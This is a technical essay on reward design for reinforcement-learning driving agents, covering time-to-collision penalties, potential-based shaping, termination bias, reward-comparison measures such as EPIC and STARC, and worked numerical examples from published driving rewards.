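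The multiplying factor still fails the loop test, but circling cannot earn unlimited reward if the underlying progress is finite. Jaeger and colleagues reward the percentage of the route completed, which cannot exceed 100 in total, and the TTC factor can only reduce that reward.

### Two meanings of "potential"

The word "potential" has an older use in robotics that can cause confusion. An artificial potential field assigns each position a number that is high near obstacles and low near the goal. The planner moves the robot toward lower values, as if obstacles pushed it away and the goal pulled it in. When researchers apply the idea to reinforcement learning, they often subtract the field's value from the reward at every step, which makes it a plain penalty despite its name.

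Hao's robot arm has to reach past two pillars without seeing them, and the reward includes such a field, even written Φ. Within 8 cm of a pillar, at clearance d, its value is

((0.08 − d)/0.08)²

with d in metres. It is 1 at the surface and 0 from 8 cm outwards. At a clearance of 4 cm it is 0.25, so an arm that spends ten steps there loses 2.5 points, before any weighting. If the designer used minus the field as a shaping potential without discounting, the arm would lose 0.25 points on moving in to 4 cm, nothing while it stayed, and would regain 0.25 on moving out. Hao makes this distinction explicitly. The field term is a cost that depends on the state, the guarantee of policy invariance does not apply, and the term is there to change the optimal policy, so that the arm keeps its distance instead of skimming the pillars.

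Driving rewards can contain a term that resembles a repulsive field without being called one. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) subtracts an exponential function from the reward at every step. The function is high near obstacles and low elsewhere, and it is also a plain penalty.

The word "shaping" doesn't show whether a term meets the condition either. *Risk-Aware Reward Shaping of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses it for added terms that penalize risky driving. *RUMOR* (Martinez-Baselga, Riazuelo and Montano, 2024) uses it for two different terms in one reward for a mobile robot. The first gives 2.5 points for every metre the robot moves closer to its goal and subtracts 2.5 for every metre it moves away. The second is a plain penalty that subtracts up to 0.02 points per step when an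 obstacle is within 20 cm.

Even the first term has the exact potential form only without discounting, and the robot trains with γ = 0.99. The term's potential is −2.5 times the distance to the goal. Because the formula leaves out γ, the term equals the exact form plus a penalty of 0.025 points per metre of distance at every step. At 6 m from the goal, the shortest starting distance in training, this penalty is 0.15 points per step, more than seven times the largest penalty for being close to an obstacle.

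## When does a failing term change the best driving policy?

A term that fails the loop test can still leave the optimal policy alone in a particular task. In the truck example, overtaking returns −21 under the base reward and following returns −30. Suppose the designer subtracts w points for every second with a time-to-collision (TTC) below 3 s. Overtaking has 4 such seconds and following has none, so the returns become

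overtaking: −21 − 4w  following: −30

Overtaking remains the best policy as long as 4w is less than 9, or w is below about 2.25. At w = 2, overtaking returns −29 and following returns −30, so the penalty doesn't change the best policy even though it is not potential-based. At w = 3, overtaking returns −33 and following becomes the best policy. The agent then loses 9 points of base return, because it spends ten more seconds on the road to avoid a crash risk worth about 1 point. Raising the weight to 100 would not increase this loss, since the agent is already following.

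The critical weight is the base advantage of overtaking divided by its extra seconds of low TTC. It plays the same role as a multiplier in a problem with a safety constraint, and it differs from one encounter to the next. If the truck were slower and following took 60 s, overtaking would be 39 points better and the critical weight would be 9.75. If overtaking had the same advantage as before but needed 8 s of low TTC, the critical weight would be about 1.1. A designer normally picks one weight for all encounters, and w = 2 would leave overtaking the best policy in the first case but wrongly favor following in the second. If one overtaking attempt in 50 ends in a crash, following is already better under the base reward, and no weight changes that.

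### Parking for the bonus

If the penalty is replaced with a bonus of b points for every second in which TTC is at least 3 s, a parked car that nobody is approaching receives the bonus the whole time, because its TTC is infinite. After the time penalty, it receives b − 1 points per second. When b is above 1, the parked car therefore gains points every second without arriving. The table gives the returns with a time limit of 300 s per episode.

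| Added term | Overtake | Follow | Stay parked | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −21 | −30 | −300 | Overtake |
| −2 per second below 3 s | −29 | −30 | −300 | Overtake |
| −3 per second below 3 s | −33 | −30 | −300 | Follow |
| +0.5 per second at 3 s or more | −13 | −15 | −150 | Overtake |
| +0.8 per second at 3 s or more | −8.2 | −6 | −60 | Follow |
| +1.5 per second at 3 s or more | +3 | +15 | +150 | Stay parked |

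The best policy changes from overtaking to following when the bonus b reaches about 0.64, and from following to parking when b reaches 1. A reward for arriving could get the car moving again, but at b = 1.5 it would have to exceed 135 points, and a longer time limit would require a larger reward.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the incentive to prolong episodes survival bias. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn that reward functions written by language models can create the same incentive. They note that a one-time bonus for a milestone cannot accumulate, although it may still change which path is best.

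Parking can be optimal without any bonus if the base reward does not penalize delay. *DriveMind* (2025) describes a driving reward of −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, under which staying stationary is often the best strategy. Adding a TTC penalty to that reward would increase parking's advantage, because driving would then risk two kinds of penalty that parking avoids.

### Crashing to escape the penalty

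Suppose 60 s of driving remain and TTC will be below 3 s throughout, whatever the car does. Continuing to the destination returns −60 − 60w, and crashing at once returns −1000. The crash is the better choice if

60 + 60w > 1000

or w above about 15.7. At w = 20, driving on safely costs 1,260 points.

A car cannot keep closing on the same vehicle at that rate for a minute, so the 60 seconds would have to come from a succession of vehicles, for example in traffic where drivers keep cutting in. More plausibly, the 60 seconds would be scattered over a longer drive, which lowers the threshold because the time penalty adds up. With ten minutes left to drive, that penalty alone comes to 600 points and the threshold falls to about 6.7. Discounting raises the threshold because it shrinks later penalties but not the penalty for an immediate crash. With the original 60 seconds and γ = 0.99 per second,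 the threshold is about 21.

This is usually called termination bias, and it is easy to produce. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes one with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or step into the third, which ends the episode. It should keep moving if the reward is +1 per step and leave at once if it is −1.

*Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (Kobayashi, 2023) tests a similar change of sign on a simulated double pendulum that the agent must keep upright. Kobayashi shifted the reward by a constant to make it always positive or always negative, and trained twelve agents on each version. With one learning algorithm, the average score was 5,500.9 for the positive version and 35.6 for the negative one. Kobayashi's remedy assigns a deliberately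 low value to whatever follows termination, which in driving amounts to a larger crash penalty. It raised the negative version's score to 6,019.9.

*Beyond Policy Support* avoids most of the problem by multiplying the reward for progress by factors that reduce it for poor driving but never make it negative. The separate time-to-collision penalty can still make the total reward for a step negative.

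### Following too closely for free

A penalty based only on TTC is zero for a car that follows 3 m behind another at the same speed. If the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower does not react, the gap closes in √(2 × 3/8) = 0.87 s, and the cars collide at a relative speed of about 7 m/s. TTC drops below 3 s about 0.12 s after the braking starts. An agent that receives its reward once a second might crash before it receives any penalty for low TTC.

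The car can also get that close without a penalty. Suppose it is 30 m behind the truck and closing at 10 m/s, so its TTC is 3 s. If it brakes just hard enough to hold TTC at 3 s, which avoids the penalty, the gap shrinks to 3 m in about 7 s.

Suppose that the original 30 s of following were at a gap of 30 m. Following at 3 m instead puts the car 27 m further forward, so at 15 m/s it arrives 1.8 s earlier, which is worth 1.8 points. Suppose also that at 3 m one drive in 1,000 ends in a crash because the truck brakes hard. Following at 3 m then returns about −29.2, which is better than following at 30 m. Once w exceeds about 2.05, it is also better than overtaking. The penalty would then have replaced overtaking with a manoeuvre that is eight seconds slower and just as likely to end in a crash.

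Delavari and colleagues list time-headway rewards, meant to discourage tailgating, separately from TTC penalties, and at least one CARLA agent in their review uses both. At 3 m and 15 m/s the headway is 0.2 s, so a headway term would penalize this case. That term would be another plain penalty with its own critical weight.

### How much base return can a term cost?

All these losses obey one inequality. Write G_R(π) for the expected return of a policy π under the base reward and G_F(π) for its expected return from the shaping term alone. Expected return is a sum over transitions, each weighted by how often the policy makes it. As Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out, this makes it a linear function of the reward, so the return under R + F is G_R(π) + G_F(π). Let π be optimal under R and π′ optimal under R + F. Then π′ does at least as well as π under R + F:

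G_R(π′) + G_F(π′) ≥ G_R(π) + G_F(π)

Rearranging gives

G_R(π) − G_R(π′) ≤ G_F(π′) − G_F(π)

The left side of the inequality is the base return that the designer loses. It can't exceed the difference in shaping return between the new optimal policy and the old one. For a potential-based term this difference is zero, and the inequality reduces to the guarantee of the 1999 theorem. In the truck example with w = 3, the new policy incurs no penalty and the old one incurs a penalty of 12 points, so the loss is at most 12 points, and the actual loss is 9.

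If the penalty is always between 0 and w per step, the total discounted penalty under any policy is at most w + γw + γ²w + … = w/(1 − γ), so the loss cannot exceed that amount. This bound is weak because it uses no knowledge of traffic. For w = 3 and γ = 0.99, it allows a loss of 300 points. For a bonus, the same argument works with the difference between its largest and smallest values in place of w. Without discounting or a time limit, there is no bound, as the parked car example shows.

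The penalty on the old optimum gives a tighter bound. The new optimum's penalty can't be negative, so the loss is at most w times the number of low-TTC seconds under the old optimum, or 4w here. The designer may not know the optimal policy, but the inequality holds for any policy in place of π, such as that of a careful human driver. If that driver averages 5 s of low TTC per trip, an agent that is optimal at w = 2 will be at most 10 points worse than the driver under the base reward. An agent whose training stopped short of the optimum could be worse by that shortfall as well.

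### When nothing changes

The same reasoning gives a condition under which the penalty costs nothing. In each state, compare the best action with the best of the actions that are not optimal. The difference between their Q-values under the base reward is the action gap. Let δ be the smallest action gap in any state. A penalty between 0 and w lowers every optimal Q-value by at least 0 and at most w/(1 − γ). If

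w < (1 − γ)δ

then no inferior action can catch up with the best one. The penalty may break a tie between actions that were equally good, but every policy it makes optimal was optimal before.

This condition is sufficient but much stricter than necessary. With γ = 0.99 per second, the advantage of overtaking shrinks from 9 points to about 7. If the choice between overtaking and following is treated as a single decision, the condition requires a weight below 0.07, but the best policy actually changes at a weight between 1.7 and 2.1, depending on when the low-TTC seconds occur. The gap arises because the condition assumes that a policy might incur the penalty forever, whereas overtaking incurs it for four seconds.

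In a realistic simulator, the action gaps are also much smaller than 7 points. An agent that chooses a steering angle and throttle ten times a second can correct most choices a moment later, so braking for one step too long may reduce its return by a few hundredths of a point. With gaps that small, the condition holds only if the penalty is close to zero.

Suppose the car in the truck example can also pull out earlier, which takes 21 s with the same crash risk and has only 2 s of low TTC. Its return is −22 − 2w. Pulling out earlier becomes the best policy at w = 0.5, well below the earlier threshold of 2.25, but it lowers the base return by only 1 point. Following becomes the best policy only at w = 4. With finer control over the car, the optimal policy changes at lower weights, but the first changes lower the base return only slightly. A designer who requires an identical policy will therefore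 reject weights that do very little damage.

### What ending the episode adds to a crash

A crash incurs an explicit penalty and ends the drive. The total loss is larger than that penalty if the rest of the drive would have had positive value, and smaller if it would have brought mostly penalties. In the truck example, the agent loses 1000 − 20 = 980 points by crashing with 20 s left. Adding a TTC penalty lowers the value of every drive that has low-TTC seconds ahead, so it reduces the total loss from crashing. A bonus for every step survived increases that loss.

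Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, measured such a hidden cost in cars at one-tenth scale that learn to race on a walled track. When the car hits a wall, a fixed controller backs it away and driving resumes within a few seconds. The usual learning rule nevertheless treats the collision as the end of the episode and counts nothing after it. Compared with the return of a car that does drive on, this removes

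E[γ^(τc + τres) V(s_rec)]

where τc is the number of steps up to and including the collision, τres is the number of steps that recovery takes, and V(s_rec) is the value of driving on afterwards. Honda and colleagues call this the hidden collision penalty. It increases as recovery gets faster, because a car that is soon back on the track has more to lose from a rule that ignores everything after the collision.

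On one simulated track, recovery from a collision took 38 steps on average. At γ = 0.99, this delay should reduce the value of later driving by about 32%, but the usual rule removes all of that value. The return was about 26 points far from any collision. Just before a collision, it fell by about a third if later driving counted and to almost zero if it did not, a difference of roughly 17 points. The explicit collision penalty was at most 3 points at that track's speed limit.

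Honda and colleagues replaced the rule with one that counts the driving after recovery and discounts it by the time lost. On that track, the share of test runs with a collision fell from 70% to 3%, and the average return rose from 52.9 to 139.7. They argue that the old penalty for crashing made the value drop suddenly next to a wall, which is hard for a neural network to learn, while the new rule leaves only a shallow dip. The new rule still has to account for the time recovery takes, because every test run ended in a collision when they treated recovery as instantaneous.

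The new rule improved driving only when combined with another part of the method, which subtracts a running average from every reward to stabilize learning. Without this step, the new rule did no better than the usual one on any of the three simulated tracks. With a different learning algorithm, the full method improved the return on two tracks and lowered it on the third. The formula for the hidden penalty does not depend on these results, but the experiments give only indirect evidence of how much the penalty harms driving.

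A serious crash on a public road ends the drive, so counting no reward after it describes the task correctly. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this choice for mobile robots. The robot continues in the same scene after its first collision, which gives it more practice near obstacles, but the learning rule still treats every collision as final because any collision counts as failure in the tests. With one extra chance per episode, the success rate in an unfamiliar environment rose from 74% to 80%.

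If a crash ends the episode, the crash penalty must be larger than the later penalties the agent avoids by crashing. With a time penalty of 1 point per second and a TTC penalty of w points per second, the penalties over the rest of a crash-free drive total at most (1 + w)/(1 − γ). At w = 2.25 and γ = 0.99 this is 325 points, so a crash penalty of 1,000 is ample. Without discounting, the limit is (1 + w) times the length of the longest possible episode in seconds. For a 300 s episode this is 975 points, so a crash penalty of 1,000 is only just enough.

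### Solving a small model first

A designer can find most of these faults before training a neural network. A coarse model of the road, with a few dozen levels each for the gap and the two speeds, is small enough to solve exactly by applying the Bellman equation until the values stop changing. The designer solves the model without the safety term and then with it at several weights, and calculates the base return, crash rate, share of drives that arrive and smallest headway for each solution. Because the solutions are exact, any loss of base return is caused by the change in reward, not by poor training.

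Testing a few weights can show whether the term changes the optimal policy over a whole range. For any fixed policy, the return under R + wF is linear in w, so a policy that is optimal at both w = 0 and w = 2 is also optimal at every weight in between. If the optimal policy differs between the two, the designer can repeatedly halve the interval to find the weight at which it changes.

The model has to include the situations in which the term could distort the best policy. A model with one truck and two manoeuvres would reveal the critical weight of 2.25 but none of the other three distortions. To reveal those, it also needs somewhere to park, a stretch of traffic where low time-to-collision is unavoidable, and a lead vehicle that sometimes brakes hard. The crash probabilities are the least reliable part of the model because the designer has to assume them, and an error in them directly changes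 the base advantage.

A short trial run in the full simulator is also useful. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* flags a reward for revision if the run's average shaped return is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time. With thresholds suited to the scale of the reward, this rule would catch a car that parks to collect a bonus. It would miss a change from overtaking to following, because the car reaches its destination either way.

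### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Researchers have also developed measures that compare two reward functions directly and ignore differences that cannot matter. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first converts each reward R into a standard form:

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

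Here S, A and S′ are a randomly drawn state, action and next state. If R contains a potential-based term, the averages cancel it. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards over a sample of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). This distance ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 for two rewards that differ only by a potential-based term and a positive scale factor.

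This makes EPIC a good test of whether a programmer has implemented a potential-based term correctly. In a simple task with a point moving on a line, Gleave and colleagues measured distances below 0.001 between rewards that were equivalent in this sense. A plain TTC penalty will give a positive distance, and it is harder to say what follows from it. Their bound on the loss of return is

16K‖R‖(1 − γ)⁻¹ × distance

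where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the base reward and K measures how badly the sample covers the transitions that the optimal policies make. With γ = 0.99, K = 1 and a typical reward of 1 point per second, a distance of 0.01 still allows a loss of 16 points, more than the 9 at stake behind the truck. A large distance doesn't prove harm either. Gleave and colleagues found a distance of 0.27 between two rewards that have the same optimal policy as long as the agent's moves never go wrong.

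The result also depends on which transitions are in the sample. In one experiment, a false reward matched the true one everywhere except near a remote spot, where it gave more reward than the goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on a sample from random movement and 0.00005 on a sample from an expert, yet agents trained on it performed terribly. Only a mixture of the two samples revealed the problem, with a distance of 0.397. For a TTC penalty, a sample of ordinary motorway driving might contain no long stretch of dense traffic, and the distance would not reveal that the agent might prefer to crash there.

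EPIC draws next states independently of the current one, so it evaluates rewards for impossible jumps, such as a gap shrinking from 300 m to 5 m in one step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a reward learned from data gives inaccurate values for such transitions, and proposes a measure based on more realistic ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) reports that both measures become unreliable when the sample covers only a small part of the possible transitions, which is normal for a driving simulator.

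The STARC measures (for standardized reward comparison) account for the dynamics of the task. To compare two rewards, one version replaces each with the expected value of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over the next state S′, where V is the value of some fixed policy under that reward. It then scales both results to the same size and measures the distance between them. Skalse and colleagues proved that a STARC distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order in that environment. They also proved that it bounds the worst-case loss from above and below, which EPIC does not. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, STARC's correlation with the actual loss was 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

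Their proofs assume finitely many states and actions, and estimates are noisy in continuous tasks. For a simulated robot arm, they estimated a distance of about 0.90 between a reward and a potential-shaped copy of it, although the true distance is 0. The estimates still ranked four alternative rewards in the expected order of distance from the original, from the equivalent copy to the exact opposite. The method also has to estimate V for each reward, which Nyanhongo and colleagues note can take about as much computation as learning a policy. They list screening candidate rewards before training as one use for measures that need less computation.

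A further difficulty for safety terms is that STARC bounds the loss as a share of the range between the best and worst possible returns. In the truck example, the best return is −21 and the worst is about −1300, from a policy that waits for almost 300 s and then crashes. Following instead of overtaking loses 9 points, which is 0.7% of that range. A designer who sees a small STARC distance could therefore miss the change they want to detect, from overtaking to following. Solving the small model at w = 3 would reveal it.

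## What do published driving rewards and experiments show?

A plain penalty can preserve the optimal policy at one weight and change it at another, so the harm depends on the weight designers choose. Knox and colleagues collected these weights from 19 papers published between 2017 and 2020. They tested the rewards by calculation, without training any agents, and the same tests work on newer rewards.

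### Shaping in 19 early papers

Knox and colleagues selected the 19 papers by taking every one they found on reinforcement learning for driving at leading robotics and machine-learning venues and adding several from respected driving venues. They counted a reward term as shaping if it rewarded a way of driving instead of an outcome. They were confident that 13 papers used shaping and 4 did not, and they considered the other 2 debatable. The shaped rewards encouraged behavior such as staying near the lane center, avoiding lane changes or steering straight.

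Two of the 13 papers used distance to other vehicles. *Learning Hierarchical Behavior and Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2020) gives the car 0.02 points per meter of longitudinal distance and 0.1 points per meter of lateral distance to the nearest vehicle, at every time step of its planned path. If no vehicle is within 20 m, the formula uses 20 m longitudinally and 3.5 m laterally, which gives 0.75 points per step. A car 5 m directly behind another gets 0.1 points. Reaching the goal gives 100 points, about the same as the distance term gives over 133 steps on an empty road.

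For ten of the papers, the researchers worked out the whole reward in detail, usually by writing to the authors. Eight of these ten used shaping. None of the eight described which part of the reward was the true objective and which was shaping, and none discussed policy invariance. Two acknowledged using shaping, and only one of those, a paper on a racing game, discussed a drawback. Its cars did not take the best line around the track, partly because the reward kept them near the center.

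Only three of the eight papers reported the agents' return. The others compared agents by measures such as collisions, so when an agent crashes often, it is hard to tell whether training failed to maximize the reward or the reward was badly designed.

Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward separately and reporting both the true and shaped returns. In the truck example with a penalty of 3 points per second of low TTC, the shaped return is −30 for following and −33 for overtaking, while the true return is −30 for following and −21 for overtaking. A designer who looked only at the shaped returns would conclude that an agent that follows has learned well, even though overtaking would earn 9 more points of true return.

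The designers of eight rewards told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their terms and weights. All had adjusted them by trial and error until the trained agent drove satisfactorily. Knox and colleagues object that this fits the reward to one algorithm and one length of training, and that the reward may behave differently under other conditions. They do not object to tuning a shaping term this way if the true reward stays fixed, because shaping is then part of the training method.

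One of the ten rewards has a term close to the potential form, apparently by accident. In the 2017 paper that introduced the CARLA simulator, the agent loses 2 points times any increase in the share of the car that overlaps the oncoming lane, and it regains the points when the car moves back. Without discounting, an agent that overtakes and returns to its own lane therefore loses no points overall through this term. Another of the ten rewards, published in 2018 and also used in CARLA, deducts 100 points for overlapping the oncoming lane and returns none when the car leaves it.

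### Crashing halfway or staying parked

Comparing two simple cases can reveal serious faults in a reward. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the second, so a sensible reward should give it the higher return.

Ignoring discounting, Knox and colleagues could calculate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those gave the crash the higher return. In the CARLA paper's reward, for example, each meter of progress adds 1 point, while the collision term subtracts at most 0.00002 points because damage is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A car that crashes after 500 m therefore gets about 500 points, and a parked car gets none. The agent still has a reason to avoid crashing, since a crash ends the episode and forfeits the rest of the route. But if it can only drive dangerously or stay parked,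 the reward favors driving.

The two rewards that passed this test went on to a stricter one, which adds a successful drive and measures how much risk the reward tolerates. Let p be the probability that a drive succeeds and 1 − p the probability that it ends in the halfway crash. At the indifference point, driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

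Solving for p gives p/(1 − p) successful drives per crash. The drive that crashes adds half a route, so the distance per crash is (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) times the route length.

One of the two is the intersection reward, which gives +1 for a successful crossing, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each 0.2 s step. With a 20 s time limit, waiting throughout returns −1. If a crossing takes 5 s, success returns 0.75 and a crash halfway returns about −10.12. Crossing and waiting then have the same expected return at 9.12/1.75, or about five, successful crossings per crash. An agent that crashes on one attempt in ten should therefore still cross instead of waiting.

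None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than the researchers' estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. The strictest would still favor driving over parking for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine came from the racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

The truck example's base reward does badly here too. Parking for the full 300 s returns −300, a successful overtaking drive returns −20, and a crash after 10 s returns −1010. Driving and parking therefore have equal expected returns at 710/280, or about 2.5, successes per crash. On a 500 m route, driving scores higher than parking as long as the car covers more than about 1.5 km per crash. A TTC penalty of 2 points per second raises this distance only to about 1.6 km, because it lowers the returns of successful and failed drives by similar amounts. Raising it to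 1,000 km would require increasing the crash penalty from 1,000 points to about 560,000.

An indifference point measures how much crash risk would be acceptable under the reward if the agent had no safer way to drive without added drawbacks. It does not predict how often the trained agent will crash. In the truck example, such a way exists, so the best policy crashes once in 1,000 attempts, far less often than would be acceptable under the reward. The indifference point matters most in bad weather or unfamiliar traffic.

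A large crash penalty can also make learning harder. While an agent still drives badly, it may earn more reward by staying still, and if it learns to do that, it gets no practice. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or using explicit shaping, instead of reducing the crash penalty in the true reward.

### When low TTC costs as much as a crash

*Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds safety terms to an existing CARLA reward. The existing reward gives 1 point per step for each m/s of forward speed, subtracts 10 points per step above 8 m/s and subtracts 200 for a collision. It also has small penalties for leaving the lane and for sharp steering, and a constant of −0.1. The new terms subtract 200 points at every step in which TTC to a vehicle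 ahead is below a threshold, 50 points for low lateral TTC and 2 points for jerky steering.

A step with low TTC therefore receives the same penalty as a collision. A perfect step earns 7.9 points, so about 25 are needed to offset one low-TTC step.

Tang and colleagues end an episode when "the number of collisions exceeds one". Read literally, this means that the second collision ends it, though they may have meant the first. The difference affects what the weights imply:

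- If the first collision ends the episode, crashing also forfeits all later reward. With γ = 0.99 per step, that is worth at most 790 points. Crashing at once is then better than driving on if the car would otherwise face seven or more consecutive steps of low TTC.
- If the car can drive on after the first collision, it forfeits nothing. A collision is then worthwhile as soon as it shortens the period of low TTC by two steps.

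At the usual CARLA step of 0.1 s, seven steps take less than a second. The agent won't necessarily seek out crashes, because it normally has to pass through a period of low TTC to reach one. If the threshold is 3 s and the car closes in at constant speed, it receives the TTC penalty for about 30 steps and loses 6,000 points before the impact. The collision itself adds a penalty of 200, or about 3% of the total. The agent therefore has a strong reason to brake for most of the approach, but that reason comes almost entirely from the TTC penalty.

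The same weights would rule out overtaking the truck. Four seconds of low TTC span 40 steps and incur a penalty of 8,000 points. A perfect 500-step episode earns only 3,950 points before safety terms, so no gain in speed could make up for the penalty.

As Knox's group recommends, Tang and colleagues reported the return under the original reward for agents trained with and without the safety terms. The agents trained in CARLA's Town03, then drove there and in three other towns. Each pair of numbers below gives the result without the safety terms first.

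| Test setting | Base return | Share of steps completed | Safe driving distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town03, random routes | 425 → 342 | 24% → 38% | 72 → 80 m |
| Town03, roundabout | 249 → 181 | 11% → 35% | 46 → 50 m |
| Town04 | 1,510 → 418 | 16% → 49% | 220 → 91 m |
| Town05 | 786 → 381 | 23% → 39% | 123 → 50 m |
| Town06 | 947 → 1,572 | 30% → 63% | 144 → 195 m |

The base return fell in four of the five settings. The agents with safety terms left the road less often in every setting and kept going for a larger share of each episode. But in all five settings, the distance they covered either fell or grew by a smaller factor than the number of steps. In Town04, they completed three times as many steps but covered less than half the distance. This suggests that they drove much more slowly, as one would expect from a penalty of this size.

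The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. Each test used only ten episodes, and the averages for steps and distance may come from different sets of episodes. The agents were also not optimal under either reward, so the loss bound for optimal policies does not directly apply to them.

The same safety terms also raised the base return of two weaker learning algorithms in both Town03 settings. One of these drove about a centimeter without the terms and 43 m on random routes with them. Penalties for low TTC cannot make driving more attractive than standing still, so the improvement probably came from a change in how the agent learned, or from chance. If it came from learning, a term that gives the wrong objective can still help an agent that is far from optimal under any objective.

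### TTC in a standard driving score

Since 2025, researchers have also trained agents directly on a score designed for comparing planners. The PDM score (PDMS) comes from NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recordings of real traffic. The planner proposes a path for the next four seconds, and a simulation checks it while all other vehicles move as they did in the recording. The score is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C)/12

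NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. Failing either check normally sets that factor, and therefore the whole score, to 0. EP measures progress from 0 to 1, and C is 1 for a comfortable ride. The TTC component is 1 if no collision is about a second or less away at current speeds along the path, and 0 otherwise. TTC has a weight of 5/12, the same as progress.

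Suppose two paths both avoid collisions, stay on the road and are comfortable. One makes only 20% progress but passes the TTC check, so it scores (1 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.667. The other makes full progress but fails the check, so it scores (5 + 0 + 2)/12 = 0.583. The first path would still score higher with 1% progress, and the two would tie only at zero progress.

The short threshold limits how often this matters. In the truck example, TTC is below 3 s for four seconds while the car overtakes, but it may never come near 1 s. If it doesn't, overtaking passes the check and the TTC component does not penalize it. A four-second window is also too short to compare a full 20 s drive with a full 30 s drive.

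When an agent trains on PDMS, each episode is a single decision in which the agent sees a scene, proposes a path and receives a score. A potential-based term would add γ × 0 − Φ(scene), which is the same for every path in that scene. The TTC component differs between paths, so it is not potential-based. However, the benchmark's designers included it in their definition of good driving, so it is part of the base reward for an agent trained to do well on the benchmark.

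Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DriveReward*, trained several planners on PDMS. Two were versions of InternVL3, a model that processes images and text, and had first learned to imitate recorded driving. Set beside the imitation-trained versions, the planners trained on PDMS made more progress and passed the TTC check slightly less often:

| Planner | Progress | TTC check | No collision | PDMS |
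|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B, imitation | 74.9 | 93.0 | 97.5 | 80.8 |
| InternVL3-2B, trained on PDMS | 80.3 | 91.5 | 96.9 | 83.3 |
| InternVL3-8B, imitation | 79.4 | 94.8 | 98.3 | 85.6 |
| InternVL3-8B, trained on PDMS | 84.7 | 93.6 | 97.9 | 87.9 |

So training on a reward in which TTC weighs 5/12 made these planners drive less cautiously. The weights explain why this raises the score. For the smaller model, 5.4 more points of progress add 5.4 × 5/12 = 2.25 points of PDMS, before multiplying by the factors for collisions and road departures. The loss of 1.5 points on the TTC check subtracts only about 0.6. More than nine in ten paths already passed the check, so there was more to gain from progress.

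Chen and colleagues also trained the larger model on Bench2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator where the car drives whole routes. Compared with imitation, training on PDMS raised the share of successful routes from 14.5% to 25.0% and the efficiency score from 122.1 to 124.4, again with no sign of excessive caution. The comfort score fell from 42.9 to 14.8, even though PDMS gives comfort a weight of 2/12.

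A TTC term can overlap with a collision term, since TTC almost always becomes small before a collision. Knox and colleagues list such redundancy as a warning sign because it can give one outcome more weight than the designer intended. Chen and colleagues left TTC out of a test of their reward model because they considered the collision measure an adequate proxy for it. In PDMS, the overlap does no harm when an at-fault collision has already set the score to zero. The TTC component affects the score only for paths that avoid such a collision, which are also the paths where it might penalize good driving.

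### A TTC factor combined with a TTC penalty

*Beyond Policy Support* (October 2026) uses a reward that multiplies progress by a time-to-collision (TTC) factor and subtracts a further penalty when TTC is under 0.95 s. The agent learns entirely from recorded driving. It chooses its path in chunks of 32 steps, or 3.2 s. If a chunk contains a collision, its return is −5 regardless of progress, and no later reward counts.

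The factor reduces the return much less than the 200-point penalty does, because it can only remove a share of the progress reward. Suppose the car earns 1 point per step at its full speed of 25 m/s and 0.6 at the truck's speed of 15 m/s. With γ = 0.99 per step and an open road after the truck, following for 30 s and then driving at full speed returns about 62 points. Overtaking would return 100 points without the factor. If the 40 steps of low TTC came first and the factor stayed at its minimum of 0.1 throughout them, overtaking would return about 70. One crash in 1,000 attempts would lower the expected return by only about another 0.1 points. Overtaking therefore remains the better policy as long as TTC stays above 0.95 s. Below that, the separate penalty also applies and could be large enough to make following better.

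This reward treats TTC more gently, but its collision penalty is weak. On the same scale, a car that drives at full speed for 30 s and crashes in the last chunk collects 268 points before the crash and loses 5, for an undiscounted return of 263. A parked car gets 0. The reward therefore fails the crash-or-park test, as did seven of the nine rewards in the earlier survey. The main deterrent to crashing is the loss of later reward, which can reach 100 points with discounting, rather than the explicit 5-point penalty.

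This fault may matter less for an agent trained on recordings of people who rarely crash. *Beyond Policy Support* also adds training terms that keep the agent close to the recorded driving and to the way other road users behaved around it. The experiments vary these training terms and keep the reward the same, so they test the learning method but don't measure the effect of either TTC term. With the reward but without the constraint on interactions with other vehicles, the nuPlan scores differed from those of pure imitation by between −1.2 and +1.9 points. With the constraint, they were higher than imitation's in five of six tests.

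### Agents that hardly move

Extremely cautious driving is common in published results, often without any TTC term in the reward. *DriveMind* compares 14 earlier reward designs in a CARLA town, using the same network and learning settings for each. Agents trained with seven of them averaged less than 1.5 km/h and never completed a route without a collision. Two of the seven designs only penalized collisions, and their agents averaged 0.37 and 0.43 km/h. Four others scored the scene with a model that compares images with written descriptions such as "the car is about to crash".

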